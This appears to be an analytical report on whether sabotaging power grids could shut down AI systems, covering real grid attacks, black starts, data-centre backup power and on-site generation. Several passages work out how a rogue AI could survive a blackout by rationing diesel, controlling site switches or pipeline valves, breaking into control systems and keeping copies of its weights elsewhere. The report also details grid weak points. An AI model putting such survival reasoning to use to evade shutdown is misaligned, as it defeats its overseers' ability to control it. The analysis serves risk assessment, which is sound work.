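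The units could produce 4.2 gigawatts, but not all of them were running. Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian blackout specialist, told the same outlet that the grid had coped with a loss of 3 gigawatts, which is probably closer to the actual output lost. Germany shares a grid frequency with most of continental Europe, where the load is typically a few hundred gigawatts. The loss was therefore about 1% of the total, and plants in many countries could together make it up.

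Another attack that morning, in the eastern state of Brandenburg, briefly stopped one unit of a coal plant. ABC News' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) reports that neither incident caused a general outage. Police in Saxony foiled further attempts over the following days.

Investigators at first considered both a foreign state and left-wing extremists. On 8 September police arrested a 48-year-old man in the Rhineland. Letters claiming responsibility described the attacks as a protest against fossil fuels. Großwald's *Federal Prosecutor Takes Over the Grid-Sabotage Case as Constitutional Sabotage* (2026) reports that the federal prosecutor general took over the case on 10 September, treated it as sabotage against the constitutional order, and did not allege foreign direction. By 8 October an investigating judge at the Federal Court of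 Justice had put an arrest warrant into effect, according to dpa-AFX's *Sabotage am Stromnetz* (2026). If the courts find that the arrested man carried out both attacks of 1 September, then one person disconnected several large power plants in a day, but no town lost power.

Braun thinks attackers could plausibly cause large and possibly prolonged regional outages in Germany. A long national blackout would be far harder, because several failures would have to coincide, and backup systems, operators and the rest of the grid would all have to fail to contain them. Christian Rehtanz of the Technical University of Dortmund agrees, and adds that bigger attacks take more preparation, which makes discovery more likely.

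Rehtanz also says that the European grid has split into separate parts several times with only minor interruptions, which slightly understates the disruption. When it split into three in November 2006, more than 15 million households lost power, but operators rejoined the parts within about 40 minutes and restored normal supply in under two hours.

### Local attacks in Germany and the United States

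Several attacks have cut off customers, and two of the longest outages were in Berlin. The second began with arson early on 3 January 2026, in snow and frost, and ended on 7 January. It cut power to 2,200 businesses and about 45,000 households with more than 100,000 people. The city's government appointed a commission afterwards, and Broemme, Kroemer and colleagues, in *Resilienz in Berlin*, call the outage the worst power cut in Berlin since the Second World War.

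These people were about 3% of the city's population. The N−1 rule did not protect them because the fire destroyed several high-voltage cables at once. The company that runs Berlin's grid immediately designed two temporary high-voltage connections and started digging. By the first evening, it had restored power to two hospitals by rerouting it over lower-voltage lines. The commission considered the repair fast given the amount of damage.

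An earlier arson attack, in September 2025, cut power to a different part of Berlin. Harald Laatsch, an opposition member of Berlin's parliament, stated in a written question to the city government, *Linksterroristischer Anschlag / Treptow-Köpenick Stromausfall infolge eines Brandanschlags am 09. September 2025* (2026), that about 50,000 households lost power, some for more than 60 hours. The government's reply neither confirmed nor disputed these figures. The European Conservative's *Six Months On, Berlin Police Target Left-Wing Extremists Over Blackout* (2026) also gives a total of almost 50,000 households.

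The best-documented American cases date from 2013 and 2022. The table compares them with the German ones.

| Place and date | Effect on customers | Time to restore supply |
|---|---|---|
| California, April 2013 | No major outage, though 17 transformers were out of action | None needed; repairs took nearly four weeks |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | About 45,000 customers lost power | Four days |
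| Pierce County, Washington, December 2022 | More than 14,000 customers lost power | Within a day for most |
| Berlin, September 2025 | About 50,000 households lost power | More than 60 hours for some |
| Berlin, January 2026 | About 45,000 households lost power | A little over four days for the last |
| Rhineland, September 2026 | No loss of supply, with 4.2 GW of plants offline | None needed; plants expected back within one to five days |

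The Californian attack did by far the most damage to transformers but caused almost no interruption, because operators could reroute power. Moore County had too few alternative routes, so customers had to wait for the utility to repair or replace equipment. The length of an outage is therefore a poor measure of how much an attacker destroyed. Crews usually restore supply by rerouting power or making a temporary connection, and finish the permanent repair weeks or months later.

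Motives vary as well. One of the two men who admitted the attacks in Washington state said they wanted to cut the power so they could burgle a shop.

Attacks of this size are becoming common in Germany. A suspected arson attack in June 2026 caused a large outage and several million euros of damage in the southern city of Reutlingen, according to ntv's *Großflächiger Stromausfall in Reutlingen* (2026). In October a fire cut off power to an industrial estate in Berlin's Marzahn district, and police representatives quoted in MOZ's *Ermittlung nach Feuer in Berlin* called it an attack.

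Governments and utilities are also getting better at repair. In response to the January outage, VKU, the association of Germany's municipal utilities, proposed a national reserve that could restore a local supply within 24 hours of activation (*Nationale Reserve Blackout & Krisenintervention*, 2026). The reserve is meant for attacks that disable more equipment than the N−1 rule allows for. If it works, the next outage like Berlin's might last one day instead of four.

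### Restarting a dead grid

When a whole grid goes down, rerouting is no help because there is no live power to reroute. Most large power plants cannot simply switch themselves back on. A coal or nuclear plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. Operators therefore begin with a black start, using the few plants that can start without outside power. It usually goes like this:

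1. Control room staff find out which parts of the grid are dead and which, if any, are still live. They open switches to divide the dead grid into sections, so that the first plant to start does not have to supply a whole country at once.
2. A black-start plant begins to generate. It is often a hydro plant, which needs little more than a battery or a small diesel generator to open its gates and magnetise its generator. Some gas turbines and large batteries can do the same job.
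3. Operators connect a line from this plant to a larger one and use the power to start the larger plant's pumps and fans. A long line with almost no load tends to push the voltage too high, so they have to correct for that as they go.
4. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because the plants need some load to run steadily but cannot take much at a time.
5. Several powered islands grow in this way. Before joining two of them, operators match their voltage and frequency and wait until their currents rise and fall together. A bad match could damage generators or bring both islands down.
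6. The joined islands supply the remaining plants and customers. Staff keep some capacity in reserve throughout, in case a plant fails again.

The frequency formula from the earlier sections explains why the blocks in the fourth step have to be small. On an island with 400 megawatts of plant, a normal frequency of 50 hertz and an H of 4 seconds, reconnecting 20 megawatts adds 5% to the load, and the frequency begins to fall by 50 × 0.05 ÷ 8, or about 0.3 hertz a second. On the full European grid, the same 20 megawatts would barely change the frequency. Homes that have been without power for hours also draw more than usual at first, because refrigerators and heaters all come on together. A district that normally uses 10 megawatts might briefly need 20.

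Restarting a grid after a blackout is much easier if a neighbouring country still has power, because it can send electricity across the border to start plants and hold the frequency steady while operators reconnect customers.

### How fast an undamaged grid came back

Spain and Portugal carried out a black start on 28 April 2025, after almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal, home to more than 50 million people, lost power at 12:33. Spain alone had been drawing about 25 gigawatts. The European expert panel investigating the blackout traced the final collapse to excessively high voltage. Plants disconnected to avoid damage, which pushed the voltage up further and caused more plants to disconnect. There was no sabotage, and nearly all the equipment still worked.

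The first line from France was live again at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse. A link from Morocco followed at 13:04, and several Spanish hydro plants began black starts in the first hour. Portugal's two black-start plants failed in their first attempts and succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26. A line from Spain began supporting the restoration at 18:36. Operators finished restoring Portugal's high-voltage grid at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, nearly 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse.

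Italy's national blackout of September 2003 was similarly long. Power returned to the mainland and Sicily after about 18 hours. In the North American blackout a month earlier, most of the 50 million affected customers had power back within two days, but parts of the United States waited up to four days.

All these grids could draw on live neighbours or on sections that had kept power. If all of continental Europe lost power at once, the first plants would have to start without outside help. Nobody has ever had to restart a grid that large. Doing so would probably take days, and possibly longer if many plants failed to start at the first attempt, as Portugal's did.

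Every stage of restoring Spain's power needed people in control rooms, power plants and substations. The half-day blackout would have been permanent without them or something else to do their work. The sabotage argument assumes that such staff are alive, as they were in Spain, where the first line was re-energized within minutes.

### Ukraine

Russia has been attacking Ukraine's power system since October 2022, in the longest sustained campaign against any modern grid. This campaign is the best evidence of what happens when an army repeatedly attacks a grid, trying to destroy equipment faster than crews can repair it.

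On 23 November 2022 most of Ukraine lost power, and all the nuclear plants under Ukrainian control disconnected from the grid. A day later the grid was meeting about half of demand, and the nuclear plants soon reconnected. By April 2023, after a lull in the attacks, Ukraine had enough electricity to resume exports.

The later attacks did more lasting harm because they destroyed power plants. Ukraine lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity between March and May 2024. That September, the International Energy Agency estimated that Ukraine had lost more than two-thirds of its pre-war capacity, including plants in occupied territory. In January 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country had about 11 gigawatts available, roughly 60% of the 18 it needed in a very cold winter.

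Even then the grid did not shut down for good. Utilities cut off districts in turn, often for many hours a day, and neighbouring countries supplied power. Crews repeatedly repaired the same sites, using equipment donated from abroad. More than three years of attacks by a large military produced a severe, chronic shortage and some short periods of near-total blackout.

Iraq's grid fared worse than Ukraine's. By the end of the 1991 Gulf War, bombing had cut Iraq's electricity output to about 4% of its prewar level, and four months of repairs restored it to only about a quarter of that prewar level. Sanctions made it hard for Iraq to buy parts, whereas Ukraine's allies supplied them. Outside help may affect recovery as much as the original damage does.

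In a long shortage, governments also have to choose who gets the remaining power. A country with 60% of its normal supply can run a hospital, an arms factory or a data centre at full power all day by giving other customers less. So destroying 40% of a grid's supply might not switch off any of its AI systems if the government chose to keep them running.

### The wait for a new transformer

Large power transformers are the hardest equipment to replace quickly. Manufacturers build most of them to order because voltage, capacity and dimensions differ from site to site, and only a limited number of factories can make the biggest ones. They can weigh hundreds of tonnes, so moving one may take a special railway wagon or a slow road convoy.

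The average US wait for a transformer was about 50 weeks in 2021, according to Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy. By the second quarter of 2025 it was 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, for power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect power plants to the grid. The International Energy Agency found in 2025 that some buyers were waiting up to four years. New power plants, ageing grids and data centres all add to demand, so the AI industry is competing for the transformers that utilities would need after an attack.

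These figures overstate how long an outage would last, because they describe an ordinary buyer joining the end of the queue. After a disaster, a government could take over orders that were nearly finished, and utilities could move working transformers from less important sites. Many companies keep spares, and American utilities have agreed to share some of theirs after an attack. In a 2012 trial, the US Department of Homeland Security and its partners moved specially designed spare transformers from St Louis to Houston and had them working within a week.

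Repair time depends mainly on how many machines are destroyed compared with the number of suitable spares. While there are enough spares, repairs take days or weeks, and customers may not notice the damage if power can take another route. Once the spares run out, each further loss may take a year or more to replace, and the area has to manage with less power or with temporary equipment. The recent attacks in Germany destroyed far too little to exhaust the spares. Ukraine ran out of spares for some types of equipment and depended on foreign donors.

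### Three sizes of outage

A local outage lasts from hours to several days and affects anything from a district to a county. Sabotage has repeatedly caused outages of this size, with little money and few people, and will almost certainly do so again. The Berlin commission wants the city to prepare for a larger event that affects several districts for ten days. It chose ten days because of the security situation, and did not estimate how likely such an event is. The January outage lasted less than five days.

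A national outage without much damage lasts from about half a day to several days. Sabotage has caused at least one, in January 2015, when an insurgent attack set off a blackout across about 80% of Pakistan, an area home to some 140 million people. Much of the supply returned within a day. Pakistan's grid was already short of power and had little margin for a sudden loss. On a strong grid with many connections to its neighbours, a small group would probably need luck to cause such an outage, such as other failures happening at the same time. The Iberian blackout is a reason to take the possibility seriously, since a modern grid collapsed there without an attack.

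The third size of outage is a long one with destroyed equipment, which leaves part or all of a country short of power for months or years. So far only wars have caused one. A small group is very unlikely to cause one, because it would have to destroy far more equipment than spares could replace, and keep doing so while police searched for it and crews made repairs. A state with a large military could cause one in a weaker country, though Ukraine's experience suggests that rationing would be more common than a total blackout. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth is another proposed cause of widespread damage, but only a state could carry out such an attack.

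The most likely outages would also do the least to disable AI. A local outage affects only the computers in one area, so a rogue AI with copies elsewhere would lose very little. A national blackout would affect more of them, but it might be over by the next morning, and a data centre with backup power could run through much of it. Only a longer outage would set back a large AI project by months, and an attacker would need something close to a war to cause one.

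## What data centres do when the grid fails

Most data centres keep running through a blackout. Their owners expect occasional grid failures, so they install batteries that take over at once and diesel generators that start within a minute. Many sites can run for one to three days before they need more fuel. The equipment also reacts to disturbances far smaller than a blackout. On 22 July 2026, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid at the same time after a fault on a single line. The computers kept running, and grid operators had to handle a sudden surplus of nearly 4 gigawatts.

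### The first minute

A server's power supply typically stores enough energy to keep it running for 10 to 20 milliseconds without input, or about one cycle of the alternating current. A short circuit on a nearby high-voltage line can lower the voltage for longer than that, even if the grid's protection works perfectly. During an incident in Virginia in July 2024, the voltage repeatedly fell to between 25% and 40% of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds at a time, which would probably have crashed unprotected servers.

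An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) keeps servers running when grid power fails by switching them to stored energy within a fraction of a cycle. NERC's *Incident Review*, published in January 2025, describes three designs. Some sites have large units of 2 to 5 megawatts with banks of batteries. Others put a small unit of 3 or 4 kilowatts in each server rack. Rotary systems use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning until a clutch connects a diesel engine. Batteries usually last minutes and flywheels seconds, which is long enough to cover a dip in voltage or start an engine.

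If the voltage recovers, a battery UPS normally switches the servers back to the grid within seconds. A rotary system usually stays on diesel until somebody switches it back by hand. Many data centres also count voltage dips, and typically three within a minute move the whole site to backup power until staff reconnect it.

If the voltage does not recover, the diesel generators start, usually reaching full speed in about ten seconds. Controls then connect the servers and cooling equipment in stages. Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (2026) that there is often no bang or smoke, and the site loses no work.

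### How long the diesel lasts

The industry's best-known design standard comes from the Uptime Institute, a firm that certifies data centres. It requires enough fuel on site for at least 12 hours at full load. Many operators keep one to three days' worth and have contracts for deliveries after that. The running time is

t = V ÷ (r × P)

where V is the fuel in litres, r is the litres burned for each kilowatt-hour of electricity, and P is the site's power draw in kilowatts. A reasonable value for r is 0.26. A litre of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of heat, so this rate implies an efficiency of about 38%, which is normal for a large diesel generator near full load.

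A site drawing 100 megawatts therefore burns 100,000 × 0.26, or 26,000 litres an hour, and about 1.25 million litres in 48 hours. This assumes that the 100 megawatts include cooling. *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that data centres draw on average 1.52 times as much power as their computers, though for new ones the ratio is often 1.3 or less. If the computers alone drew 100 megawatts and the ratio were 1.3, the site would burn about 1.6 million litres in 48 hours.

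The table shows how long 1.25 million litres would last at different levels of demand, and how many 30,000-litre road tankers it would take to replace the fuel as the site burned it.

| Power draw | Litres an hour | Running time on 1.25 million litres | Tankers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 MW | 260,000 | About 5 hours | 208 a day |
| 100 MW | 26,000 | 2 days | 21 a day |
| 10 MW | 2,600 | 20 days | 2 a day |
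| 1 MW | 260 | 200 days | 1 every five days |

Deliveries on this scale are practical for one site in an otherwise normal region, but much harder in a regional blackout. The Virginia data centres that left the grid in July 2026 had been drawing about 3,800 megawatts. Supplying that much power from diesel would take about a million litres an hour, or 24 million a day, which is around 4% of the diesel and heating oil the United States normally uses in a day. Hospitals and water companies would want the same tankers, and fuel depots need electricity to load them. After a day or two, the data centres still running would mostly be those with large fuel tanks, government priority or less work to do.

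The last two rows of the table matter most for an AI without human help. It could turn off nearly all the computers and save the fuel for a few. One megawatt can run several hundred AI chips, which is enough for copies of a leading model. At that load, a full tank might last for months.

In practice it would probably last less than 200 days. Cooling and electrical equipment draw some power even when most of the servers are off, and large generators burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour at low output. Engines also need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours, although a 100-megawatt site has dozens of engines that could run in turn. The AI would also need to control the site's electrical equipment. In the Uptime survey, only 16% of operators said they would let a well-trained AI reconfigure such equipment, but that restriction would matter less if the AI had broken into the control system.

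### Training sites with less backup

Some AI data centres have much weaker backup power, because a training run can restart from its last saved state. If the system saves its progress every hour, a power cut at a random moment sets the run back by half an hour on average, plus the time it takes to restart. Large training runs stop often anyway. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware and software.

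Backup for hundreds of megawatts is expensive, so some companies have decided that training does not need it. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports that some large training sites were built quickly, with relatively low resilience, using designs like those of cryptocurrency mines. Microsoft announced in 2025 that the AI chips at its Fairwater site in Atlanta would have no backup generators or UPS systems, because the local grid was reliable enough. This trend may be changing, as Uptime's analysts see newer training sites moving towards higher standards and note that interruptions become more costly as sites grow.

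Inference is usually better protected than training, because customers notice at once when it stops. A blackout is therefore more likely to interrupt the training of the next model than to shut down the models already in use. A government that wants to slow a rival's AI project could interrupt training at an unprotected site with even a short outage. But the delay would be only a little longer than the outage, unless the loss of power also damaged equipment.

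### The Virginia disconnections

Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres, and they have disconnected from the grid in large numbers at least three times. Each time, the trigger was a fault on a high-voltage line.

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a failed lightning arrester short-circuited a 230-kilovolt line. Grid equipment automatically reconnects a faulted line a few times, because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, and the repeated attempts caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The protection worked correctly every time, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected. NERC found that the customers' own equipment had disconnected all of it. About 1,260 megawatts disconnected at the third dip and stayed off for hours, because equipment at those sites counted the dips and had to be reconnected manually. The grid's frequency rose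 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle.

In the Wall Street Journal article *A New Threat to Power Grids*, Blunt and Hiller (2026) put the number of sites at about 70, while the trade magazine POWER gives 60, connected through 25 substations. Blunt and Hiller also describe a second event in February 2025, when roughly 40 data centres switched to backup power at the same moment, again removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid.

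The third event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 on the morning of 22 July 2026, a conductor pulled out of its fitting on another 230-kilovolt line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the fitting overheat. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives the timeline, with preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility:

- At 7:56:09 the line disconnected, and grid equipment began trying to reconnect it.
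- At 7:56:33 data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts left the grid. With so much less power flowing, the voltage rose.
- At 7:57:40 the high voltage caused another 1,099 megawatts to leave.
- Within nine minutes PJM, the regional grid operator, had brought supply and demand back within its normal limits.
- Within 30 minutes the data centres had reconnected.

The net loss was about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of PJM's load at the time and slightly less than the sum of the two waves. Dominion measured the loss in megawatts and did not publish a count of sites. The first wave came after the original fault and three failed attempts to reconnect the line, all within half a minute. This fits the dip-counting scheme that NERC identified in 2024, though PJM has said only that the cause was probably how data centres respond to voltage changes.

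The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, less than a tenth of a hertz above normal, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, warned that disturbances of this size and length create a risk of cascading failure. It noted that instruments could detect the swings as far away as Illinois.

Both assessments are reasonable, because the frequency was never close to dangerous but the voltage was a more serious problem. High voltage made more data centres disconnect, which tends to raise the voltage further. A similar feedback among power plants brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids in 2025. In Virginia, automatic equipment and operators stopped the feedback in time, but a future event may be larger. The separate peak loads of northern Virginia's two main data centre clusters add up to about 6,400 megawatts, and the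 July event disconnected only about 60% of that.

Such events are also common elsewhere. Bisnow, a property news site, cites a Reuters count of 30 in Texas since 2020. In one of them, 400 data centres and other industrial sites disconnected at the same time, leaving the grid with 1.7 gigawatts of excess power.

Each of these events was a success for the data centres. Savalia argues that no individual setting was wrong, because switching to a battery costs almost nothing and losing a rack of servers costs a great deal. The trouble comes from thousands of similar devices switching at once. PJM reported a blunter view from Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs its operating committee: "They should not disconnect from the grid."

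Regulators are now trying to keep data centres connected through brief faults. In September, PJM (2026) proposed making this a condition of connection for large computing sites. NERC has drafted its own standards, which would apply to sites of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). Both organisations sent proposals to the federal regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC does not expect to set minimum requirements for staying connected until 2027. The proposals would not stop a data centre from using its generators in a blackout.

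The events in Virginia count against the simplest form of the sabotage argument. The data centres' equipment protects the computers first, and the grid's other customers absorb the disturbance. Someone who blacked out a region to stop an AI would cut off homes and shops immediately, while most of the data centres kept running until their fuel ran low.

### Where backup fails

Backup power is good but far from perfect. In the 2026 Uptime survey, 47% of operators had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years, down from 74% in 2020. Power problems were the main cause of the most recent outage for 56% of respondents, though only 85 operators answered that question. Uptime does not count a grid failure as a cause, because a well-designed site should survive it, so these power problems were mostly failures of the site's own equipment.

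When a separate Uptime survey asked for up to three of the most common causes of power-related outages, 39% of respondents named the UPS, 34% the switches that transfer the load between sources, and 28% the generators. In the July survey, 44% of operators usually had a complete second set of power equipment, and another 40% had one more unit than they needed. But 89% of those who had suffered an outage said better management or procedures could have prevented it.

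These surveys do not measure how often backup power works when the grid fails, since many data centre outages happen while the grid is working. In a large blackout, some sites would fail to switch to backup power. Even if one in ten failed, most of the region's computing would still be running an hour later.

Incidents are becoming more numerous as the industry grows. DCD's *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024* takes its figures from the Energy Incident Register. Uptime finds that outages are becoming less frequent at each site, but the total number of incidents can still double because there are many more data centres. Uptime's analysts give rapid construction as one possible reason for the gradual rise in major fires.

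Fire can destroy data as well as interrupt the power supply. According to Texas A&M Engineering's *Chemical engineers fight data center fires* (2026), a damaged or badly installed battery can heat itself uncontrollably and ignite its neighbours. In South Korea in 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire while workers were removing it from a government data centre. The fire disrupted hundreds of systems and destroyed hundreds of terabytes of data. A similar fire could erase a model's weights if no copy existed elsewhere.

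Cooling can fail while the electricity stays on. Nearly all the power a computer uses becomes heat. If a 100-megawatt site had 1,000 tonnes of chilled water in reserve and its chillers stopped, the water would warm by about 1.4°C a minute, so a margin of 10°C would last about seven minutes. The generators therefore have to restart the cooling almost as quickly as they take over powering the computers. In late 2025 a mistake during maintenance stopped the chillers at a data centre used by CME, an American financial exchange, and halted trading for 11 hours.

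A data centre can also lose its connection to the outside world. Damage to fibre and other cables was the leading cause of publicly reported IT outages in 2025, at more than double its long-term average rate. These outages tend to last longer than others because somebody has to find and repair the break. The exchanges and amplifiers along a cable also need electricity, and some have less backup power than the data centres they connect. An AI in an isolated building could keep computing but could not direct machines or people elsewhere.

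Fuel is a weak point that many operators overlook. Only 65% of those in Uptime's 2026 resilience survey included fuel supplies in their risk assessments. Delivery contracts are also less reliable in a regional emergency, when many customers call the same supplier at once.

An unattended grid might last one to three days and a data centre's diesel two more, but an abandoned data centre could run for less than the combined three to five days because it would have no staff to reconnect it to the grid. A failing grid would produce many voltage dips before it collapsed, and a site that counts dips could switch to diesel on the first day. It would then burn its fuel while the grid was still live. An AI could avoid this if it controlled the switches, but otherwise it might lose its computers before the last power plants stopped.

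### Data centres hit in war

A direct attack can disable a data centre even if it has backup power. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon Web Services reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike close to another in Bahrain had damaged its infrastructure. The strikes damaged buildings and interrupted power inside them, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

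Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into zones with separate power and cooling, so that one accident should not disable them all. Two of the three zones in the Emirates were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services had trouble because they relied on the other two. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other parts of the world, and those who already had copies there could continue with little interruption.

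Such a strike can destroy chips and drives, so recovery may depend on getting new hardware, not just on the power returning. For an AI project concentrated at one site, this is a much more serious setback than a blackout. A strike would do little to a rogue AI with copies in several countries.

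## Running AI without the public grid

A data centre can run without the public grid if it has its own power plant. AI companies have begun building such plants, mainly because a grid connection can take years, and a few gigawatts of capacity are already operating. Nearly all of these plants burn natural gas from a pipeline, so they would probably stop within days if nobody maintained the gas supply. Solar panels and batteries could last for years, but a site small enough to run on them could support far fewer copies of an AI.

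### Power plants at data centres

On-site generation is a power plant that supplies a data centre all the time, unlike diesel generators, which start only when the grid fails. In mid-2026, Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, a report for the data company Cleanview, listed about 2 gigawatts operating at four US projects. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) gave the same total for the world in March. Thomas's *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW of Their Own* (2026) reported that the US figure had nearly doubled by October.

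| Campus | On-site capacity | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 and 2, Tennessee and Mississippi (xAI) | 1,498 MW of gas turbines | Running by mid-year |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | 360 MW of gas turbines | Running by mid-year, with more planned |
| Vantage VA2, Virginia | 132 MW | Running by mid-year |
| Socrates, Ohio (Meta) | 400 MW of gas turbines and engines | Due to start by September |
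| Stargate Frontier, Texas (OpenAI) | 2,582 MW of gas engines | Received its permit in November |
| Goodnight, Texas (Google) | About 930 MW of gas turbines | Planned |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico (OpenAI and Oracle) | 2,450 MW of fuel cells | Delayed by disputes over its permit and pipeline |

These plants still supply only a small share of AI computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, including their cooling, would take about 30 gigawatts. On-site plants also need spare machines to be reliable. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) calculates that a reliable gas plant needs 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre's demand. Just under 4 gigawatts of plant capacity can therefore support roughly 2.3 to 3 gigawatts of demand, or 8% to 10% of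 that 30 gigawatts.

The share is probably lower now, because companies have installed many more chips since then. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that computing capacity grows about 3.3 times a year. Power use grows more slowly, because newer chips do more computation per watt. If AI now needs 50 or 60 gigawatts, on-site plants supply about 5% of that.

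Estimates of future on-site power for data centres vary widely. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) puts the US pipeline of on-site gas projects at 47 gigawatts, while Bloomberg's article puts the worldwide pipeline at 114. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) counts 75 gigawatts of firm equipment orders. The IEA expects only 15 to 27 gigawatts to be powering data centres by 2030, and it found through satellite tracking that about a fifth of US projects had started clearing land or building.

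The computers at Stargate Frontier, one of the projects well under way, will draw about 1.4 gigawatts, or perhaps 1.8 with cooling. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's...* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the project's permit allows 620 engines. Their combined capacity is about 40% above that load, which is within the IEA's range.

A campus with its own power plant may still depend on the grid. xAI used turbines at its first Colossus site until the utility could connect it, and the turbines at Abilene may eventually become backup. Google's Meitner project combines a data centre with more than a gigawatt of wind, solar, storage and gas power (Patel, 2026, *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center...*). Holbrook and colleagues say Google's largest sites with solar and batteries remain connected to the grid. Meta's Socrates plants, however, have no grid connection.

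Running alone is also technically harder. The IEA reports that the load in AI data centres repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. A large grid absorbs such changes easily. On a 60-hertz island with an inertia constant (H) of 4 seconds, a sudden change equal to half the plant's capacity would move the frequency by 60 × 0.5 ÷ 8, or 3.75 hertz a second. The frequency would be off by 1 hertz in about a quarter of a second, faster than a turbine can respond. At Colossus 1, the load jumped by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, and xAI added 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth it. An AI trying to survive could avoid much of this problem by running a small, steady load.

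### How long each supply would last

The table shows what would happen to a site that lost the grid, all deliveries and all visiting technicians. The running times are untested estimates based on how the equipment works and on Una's figures for pipelines and reactors.

| Supply | What it needs from outside | Likely running time |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines and engines | Pipeline gas, oil, filters, parts and overhaul crews | One to three days at full load |
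| Fuel cells | Pipeline gas, replacement cells and the maker's technicians | One to three days at full load |
| Solar with batteries | Replacement inverters, batteries and cooling parts | Years, with falling output |
| Nuclear | Operators, usually a live grid, and new fuel every 18 to 24 months | Up to a week without operators, possibly a year or more with them |

Gas plants use far more fuel than a site can easily store. One Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, which Holbrook and colleagues say would run about 750 megawatts of engines. A gigawatt would therefore need about 200 million cubic feet a day. Some sites may keep liquefied gas or a second fuel for interruptions, but most of the supply must come continuously by pipeline.

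The gas already in a pipeline would last much longer at a low load. A 100-kilometre stretch of pipe about 0.9 metres wide, closed off from other customers, has a volume of about 62,000 cubic metres, so a pressure drop of 30 atmospheres would release about 1.9 million cubic metres of gas, measured at normal pressure. At 10 kilowatt-hours of heat per cubic metre and 40% efficiency, that gas would generate about 7.6 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A gigawatt campus would use that in under eight hours, but a 10-megawatt load could run for a month and a 1-megawatt load for most of a year. A real pipeline has leaks, branches and other customers, so an AI would need control of the valves to approach these times.

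The engines would outlast the fuel. According to Holbrook and colleagues, a Caterpillar engine typically runs for 20,000 hours before it needs major work on its upper parts and 80,000 hours before it needs a complete overhaul. An engine running 8,000 hours a year would reach those points after two and a half years and ten years. Oil and spark plugs need changing much sooner, but a campus with hundreds of engines could service some while the others ran.

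Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it. They rely less on scarce trades such as boilermakers, but they depend on the same pipelines. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the data centre orders, does most of the installation and maintenance with its own staff. Its cells respond too slowly to follow sudden changes in load, so they need large banks of supercapacitors, which store a small amount of energy and release it quickly.

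Solar power needs no fuel deliveries. Since June 2025, the data centre developer Crusoe and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a site in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 megawatts of panels and 63 megawatt-hours of used car batteries, with the grid as backup. If the panels average a quarter of their rated output, they supply about 3 megawatts, and full batteries could sustain that output for 21 hours. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, which implies about 41 hours of downtime. The equipment works, but availability would probably have been lower without the grid.

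Scaling up the Nevada design is harder. In a short circuit, an engine or turbine delivers five to ten times its normal current, which trips the breakers that isolate the fault. Inverters deliver only about 1.2 to 2 times their normal current, so a large solar island needs extra machines to make its protection work. A site with one or two racks could use simpler protection.

Most new nuclear plants for data centres are still only planned. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts conditional agreements with small-reactor projects at 45 gigawatts, up from 25 at the end of 2024. An existing reactor that shuts down after losing the grid also needs another source of power for cooling, because its fuel still gives off heat.

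### Why losing a site does not end a model

A data centre needs a model's weights to run it, so a company that serves a model from several regions keeps a copy in each. If one site is lost, the other copies remain intact. Copying the weights is also quick. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single drive and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 13 minutes.

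Without power, the copies eventually degrade. A heavily worn flash drive may start to lose data after about a year, while hard disks and magnetic tape usually last a decade or more.

No single campus holds a large share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment. Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and Abilene has 824. With 20% added for cooling and other losses, New Carlisle needs about 1.2 gigawatts, or 4% of the power for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025. Losing it would hurt Anthropic much more than it would reduce the world's supply of AI computing.

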